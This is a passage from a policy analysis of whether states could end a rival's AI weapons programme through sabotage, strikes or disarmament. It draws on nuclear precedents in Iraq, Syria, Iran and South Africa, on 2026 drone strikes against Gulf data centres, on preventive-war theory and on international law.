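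The evidence for resilience comes mostly from exercises and scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about a crisis caused by advanced AI. Participants prioritised fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all of which had to exist before the crisis began. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses scenarios to argue that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one. Jackson writes mainly about AI accidents, but a hospital that can keep working after its software fails is also harder to disable deliberately.

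Chip controls are least effective against cheap autonomous drones, so states may have to rely mainly on defence against them. Ukraine already uses inexpensive interceptor drones against Russian attack drones. Such defences do not require knowing whether the opponent smuggled its chips or stole its model, so they are also useful when intelligence about the programme is poor. They are less effective against unforeseen capabilities, and a poor country next to a hostile state may be unable to afford them without an ally's help.

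## Ending a programme by sabotage, attack or dismantlement

Some governments will try to end a hostile programme that others can only slow down. Nobody has publicly reported an attack on a state's AI weapons programme, so the evidence comes from attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, from Iranian strikes on commercial data centres in 2026, and from South Africa, which gave up its nuclear bombs by choice. The attackers usually damaged the buildings they aimed at, but they had much more trouble preventing reconstitution, the rebuilding of a programme after it has been damaged or dismantled.

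### What an attacker would have to remove

| Part of the programme | Can an attack remove it? | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly, if they are in a few large sites | Months to years, depending on suppliers |
| Data-centre buildings and power | Mostly | One to two years |
| Chip plants | Yes, because they are few and large | Three to five years, or longer without foreign machines |
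| Trained models | Only by destroying every copy | Hours from a copy, months without one |
| Training data | Only by destroying every copy | Hours from a copy, months or years without one |
| Skilled people | Partly | Years |
| Intent | No, and an attack may strengthen it | Not applicable |

These times depend on how much help the state can get. TSMC took more than three years to build its first Arizona plant and start mass production there. A state under export controls would take longer, because it would have to smuggle in new chips or do without machines that nobody will sell it.

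Large clusters and chip plants stay where they are, but a model is a file that its owner can copy to any number of places. If a state hides ten copies and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%.

Destroying chips therefore causes the same kind of delay as refusing to sell them. A state that loses 90% of its chips and cannot replace them has a tenfold shortfall, which better algorithms would make up in about 2.1 years on the central estimate used earlier. If it loses half, making up the shortfall would take about eight months.

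An attacker who wants a longer delay has to attack again. If the state can rebuild in 18 months, preventing it from having a large cluster for ten years takes seven attacks. Even if the attacker has a 90% chance of finding the new site in time for each attack, the chance that all seven succeed is 48%.

### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

Attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so arguments about them rest on a few cases. The most disputed is Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed in June 1981. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, and supporters argue that the attack kept Iraq from having the bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

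Iraqi sources that became available later suggest a worse result. Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work.

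Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Iraq would have done with the Osirak reactor. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, but Saddam might still have started one. It is clearer that the attack did not end Iraq's effort. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended it, and Iraq might have succeeded if it had not invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work the Modern War Institute discusses, uses the attack as an example of a "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

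The attack on Syria had a better outcome for Israel. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American intelligence later described as a nearly finished plutonium reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor.

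Syria had apparently bought one reactor from one supplier and had few people who could replace it. Israel also said nothing publicly about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to do nothing. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult in any case, so the attack may not be the only reason Syria didn't rebuild. The difference from Iraq fits the warning in the Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond to an attack by intensifying its work and moving it underground. A successful strike can then give the attacker a false sense of security.

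Stuxnet was a test of whether sabotage could avoid these problems. The worm, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. American officials told reporters that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka used inspectors' figures to show that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the same period, and she argued that the sabotage may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in its plant. Both claims could be partly right, since capacity might have grown faster without the worm. But Iran replaced the damaged machines within months, and it could learn what to defend against from researchers' published analysis of Stuxnet.

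### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* finds that the attacks probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 working centrifuges. They also destroyed its only plant for making the uranium gas that centrifuges need, and Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. But nearly 4,000 centrifuges that were not running at the time may still be usable. Most of Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% also seems to have survived, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further.

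Before the attacks, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, the estimate had not changed after two months of the much larger war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. American forces had mostly attacked conventional targets, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could readily and safely destroy.

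On these figures, the 2025 attacks added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. That time starts when Iran decides to build one, so the estimate doesn't predict when Iran will have a bomb. Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair the damaged plants. This is good evidence that the attacks achieved more than the six-month figure implies. Iran may be unable to rebuild, or it may be waiting. It may also be afraid that the United States will bomb whatever it rebuilds, in which case the threat of further attacks is part of the reason it hasn't rebuilt.

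IAEA inspectors can't check what is happening inside Iran's bombed nuclear sites, because Iran has refused them access since June 2025. In February 2026 the IAEA warned of a "loss of continuity of knowledge" about uranium that should normally be verified every month, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By November inspectors could visit almost none of Iran's declared sites except the Bushehr power plant (Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*). Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is.

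The uranium is also hard to account for. The IAEA believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, while the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thinks 60–65% may be buried there. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran keeps most of it in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not need large vehicles. In practice, the United States is now containing the uranium that the bombing did not destroy. American agencies think Iran can still reach the tunnels through a narrow opening, but are confident they would notice an attempt to remove the uranium.

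David Albright, who runs the institute, thinks killing scientists has done more lasting harm than the estimates show, because it removed practical skill that Iran needs to make a bomb work. The European Council on Foreign Relations replies that Iran has probably trained many others. Nobody outside Iran can settle this while its laboratories are closed to inspectors.

The attacks have not visibly changed what Iran's leaders want. American analysts concluded in July 2026 that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). In November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel,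 2026). He added that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats.

An AI programme would be even harder to end by attack. Bombs can destroy a large computing cluster, as they can Iran's centrifuges. A trained model is more like Iran's uranium, because it is small, portable and the product of all the earlier work. But a state can also copy its model before an attack, which Iran cannot do with its uranium.

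### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran has shown that data centres are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute describes this as the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes knocked out systems at banks and a ride-hailing service. Amazon divides its data centres in a region into separate groups so that customers can keep working if one group fails, but the drones put two of the three groups in the Emirates out of action at once.

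More than six months after the strikes, Amazon had restored only five services at each location, while more than 130 were still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain (Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*). In September Amazon acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three groups in the Emirates. But most of its customers had already moved elsewhere, some with the help of backups, according to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

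TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and state-linked media also claimed in July that Iranian cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site. Amazon's September statement confirms heavy damage across several sites in Bahrain but not this strike. Most of the region had been offline since April, so the missiles would have made little difference to customers.

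These were ordinary cloud data centres that their owners had not hidden or buried. AI data centres are usually much larger, which makes them easier to hit, and far more expensive. Hindustan Times gives a minimum cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, at which a 40 MW site with 29,000 H100s would cost about $2 billion. A long-range attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, so if even a few get through, the attacker would spend far less than the defender loses.

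The drones caused lasting damage to buildings and equipment, but most customers kept working because they could move their data and programs to other computers. A state AI programme under strict export controls would have fewer computers to move to, so an attack should disrupt it more. The state could still bury its next data centre, as officials in the Emirates are considering. That would be expensive, but it would protect the chips and make the site harder to find.

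The strikes also weakened the attacker's opponents without destroying any weapon. OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, although Amazon and Microsoft were continuing projects in Saudi Arabia. A country that attacks another's data centres should expect attacks on its own companies, including those operating in countries that took no part.

### South Africa's decision to disarm

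South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear bombs and then given them up. It had finished six and begun a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered engineers to take the bombs apart, and the engineers also destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed in 1993 that the bombs had existed. International inspectors then compared the enrichment plant's production records with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that any was missing.

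South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons although nobody had bombed its nuclear sites. Its leaders felt less threatened because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending, and they wanted to escape sanctions and isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want its successor to inherit the weapons. In each explanation, the leaders stopped wanting the bomb before they dismantled it, so the case offers little help against a government that still wants it.

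South Africa's case also shows how much of a programme can remain after a government honestly dismantles it. The country kept its enriched uranium, under international inspection, and its scientists kept their knowledge. Businessmen who had supplied its enrichment programme later made equipment for the Khan network to sell to Libya. The South African government no longer wanted a bomb, and none of this led to another one there.

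A state that wanted to give up an AI weapons programme could hand over its chips or let inspectors watch it destroy them. It could also open its laboratories and reassign its engineers. But it could not prove that it had deleted every copy of its models, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions partly by whether it gave up the hardware needed to run them on a large scale.

### Why states attack before they have to

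War destroys things that two rivals could have shared, so they should usually be able to find a peaceful bargain that both prefer. James Fearon explained in 1995 why they may fail when power is shifting. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, so its rival has no reason to trust its promises. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that this commitment problem can cause war whenever the shift is large and fast enough, even if both sides know all the facts.

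Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 units a year for ten years, or 100 in all. The declining state would have a 70% chance of winning a war now, and fighting would cost it 20. War is therefore worth

0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50

If the declining state waits a year, its chance of winning falls to 30%, and its threat to fight over the remaining 90 units is worth only 0.3 × 90 − 20 = 7. Even if the rising state hands over all 10 of this year's units, peace gives the declining state only 17. Both would do better if the rising state could reliably promise 60 of the 100 units. The rising state would keep 40, whereas a war with the same costs would leave it 10. But next year it will have no need to concede more than 7, so the declining state cannot rely on such a promise.

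The declining state might still accept peace if war were damaging enough. If its losses from fighting came to 65, an attack now would be worth only 5, less than the 10 on offer this year. Nuclear weapons discourage attack in the same way, but with far greater losses.

In a 2014 article, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that the threat of a preventive attack would often be enough to stop a state from choosing to arm if its rivals could see everything it did. War is more likely when they cannot see clearly, because the state may hope to arm unnoticed and its rivals may attack over a programme that does not exist. Their example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The argument applies well to AI, because outsiders can see large data centres but not the AI models inside them.

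The remedy is to limit the state's future power. A state that lets a foreign operator run its largest data centre, and switch it off, makes a more credible promise than one that only signs a declaration. But the state has to trust the operator, and it may refuse to if it already fears attack.

### When an attack over AI is likeliest

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this logic to artificial general intelligence. They develop a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and use it to analyse three scenarios. They examine the political effects of such a technology and do not try to predict whether engineers will build it.

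The example above suggests that leaders feel more pressure to attack when they expect a larger or faster shift in power, or expect the winner's advantage to last longer. They feel less pressure if they expect an attack to fail or bring heavy retaliation, or if they can catch up by other means, such as copying the rival's model. They are therefore most likely to attack when they expect a sudden and permanent defeat and think a strike would prevent it with fairly small losses.

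Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low. More surprisingly, they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This seems plausible, because a state that already has the technology knows what it would lose, while one that fears a rival's breakthrough has to act on a guess. The leader may also expect its new capabilities to protect it from retaliation.

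If they are right, the most likely attacker is a country that is already ahead. A coalition that has kept a hostile state short of chips and then sees it catching up is in that position. It should be especially careful about its own reasoning, because it may describe the loss of an advantage as a threat to its survival.

### A weak state, a nuclear-armed pariah and a great power

An attack is most feasible against a weak state with one important site and few ways to hit back, such as Syria in 2007. But such a state may have very little worth attacking. In the earlier example of a small state, bombing would destroy 1,000 smuggled chips that the state could replace for about $50 million. The foreign owner of its rented chips could switch them off without an attack, and the state could still run a published model on two servers. An attack would achieve more against a large cluster that the state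 had acquired with foreign help and could not replace, though by then pressuring the supplier might be more useful.

North Korea was hard to attack even before it had nuclear weapons. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking the reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people, many of them in Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea can now retaliate with nuclear weapons as well. Its AI work probably uses far fewer chips than a frontier laboratory, and some of its computer specialists work abroad. An attack would therefore risk millions of lives to destroy a small and replaceable part of the programme. Denial and defence look better than an attack unless a North Korean model threatens harm close to that of a nuclear war. Even then, the chips might be impossible to find.

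China's computing power is spread over so many sites that a limited attack would achieve very little. Huawei's Horinger site has about 4% of it. At the 4.3-fold yearly growth in effective compute estimated earlier, losing that site would set China back by about ten days. An attacker would have to destroy 77% of the country's computing power to cause a one-year delay. These figures treat all chips as interchangeable, so they understate the harm to a training run that needed the destroyed site. But Mazarr is surely right that attacking hundreds of targets in China would mean a major war.

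China's advanced chip plants are fewer, and losing them would hurt the country for years. Attacking them would equally be an act of war, and China could retaliate against TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

Covert sabotage is the more likely form of conflict between great powers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a game in which cooperation produces the most growth, but each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry less stable. Shared dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, could make cooperation possible again. The result depends on the pay-offs Root assigns, but it shows how both countries could choose sabotage even though both end up poorer.

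### Retaliation

Supporters of attacking an undeterrable state risk contradicting themselves when they argue that no threat will stop it from building the weapon but assume that fear will stop it from retaliating hard. These claims can both be true, because the state may value the programme more than revenge. But an attack also destroys some of what the state had to lose, and rulers who expect to fall anyway have little reason to hold back.

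Iran retaliated against countries and industries that had not attacked it. By September 2026 it had aimed more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates, far more than at Israel. It also severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about 20% of the world's oil supplies. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to new American assessments, Iran believes it now understands the limits of American pressure and the leverage the strait gives it. The war may therefore have made Iran more confident that it can resist threats.

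Covert sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation because the victim may not know whom to blame. A large missile strike would be obvious, but a cyberattack or an assassination might not be (Kreps and colleagues, editors' introduction). This uncertainty is also dangerous, because a state that suspects sabotage may retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

### The timing problem

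An early attack is the hardest to justify, because a half-empty building may turn out to be a civilian data centre, and threats or export controls may still work. Waiting produces better evidence but gives the state time to copy its model and prepare for an attack.

Suppose a training run on 29,000 H100s is due to take 100 days, and the state saves a copy of the model elsewhere each day. An attack on day 90 destroys the whole cluster, but the copy from day 89 survives. With 1,000 chips at another site, the state could finish the run in about ten and a half months, whereas starting over on those chips would take eight years. It could also stop training and use the model as it is.

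States that attack nuclear programmes face a similar problem with timing. Israel attacked Osirak before Iraq had started the reactor, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material. But Iraq's intentions were still unclear then, so historians can disagree about what the attack prevented. The deadline for attacking an AI programme is harder to see, because outsiders can tell when a building is nearly finished but will probably not know when a model first becomes dangerous.

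Leaders may attack because an opportunity is passing, whatever the evidence. Bloomberg notes that President Trump justified the 2026 war partly as a way to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon, although most experts thought Iran was years away from one. The intelligence estimate was shorter, at nine months to a year, but it assumed Iran had decided to build a bomb, and no public evidence shows that it had.

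### The law on preventive force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted. The Council can also authorise force when it finds a threat to international peace.

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force against an attack that is about to happen. Those who believe this is legal usually cite an 1841 letter by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, written after British forces had destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American waters. Webster argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A pre-emptive attack on an enemy about to strike might meet this test, but a preventive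 attack on a programme still a year from completion does not, and most international lawyers consider it illegal without the UN Security Council's approval.

The Bush administration argued in 2002 that states should adapt the idea of an imminent threat, because rogue states could hide their weapons and use them without warning. This argument has some merit, since a government that waits for visible preparations may act too late. But few other governments accepted it, partly because any state could use the same argument against a rival it feared. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that states with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council.

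States have not enforced the rule consistently. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak in 1981, but the attack on Syria in 2007 drew few protests. The law on cyber sabotage is less settled, although legal experts writing a manual on the subject for a NATO-accredited centre agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force.

The legal case for attacking an AI programme would be weaker than for any of the nuclear targets. Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a secret weapons programme would have broken it. No treaty forbids a state to train a large model, and training one is not an armed attack. An agreed limit on training runs would at least give the Security Council a violation to consider, but any permanent member, including China and Russia, could veto action against itself or its friends.

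Even in a lawful war, an attacker may hit only military objectives and must not cause excessive harm to civilians. Iran claimed it targeted Amazon in Bahrain because the company hosted American military work there, which Amazon declined to discuss. An American contractor told DefenseScoop that classified government work stays in data centres in the United States, but that some less sensitive data may have been affected. An attack on almost any large Chinese data centre would raise the same dispute, because one building may serve an army, a hospital and millions of shoppers.
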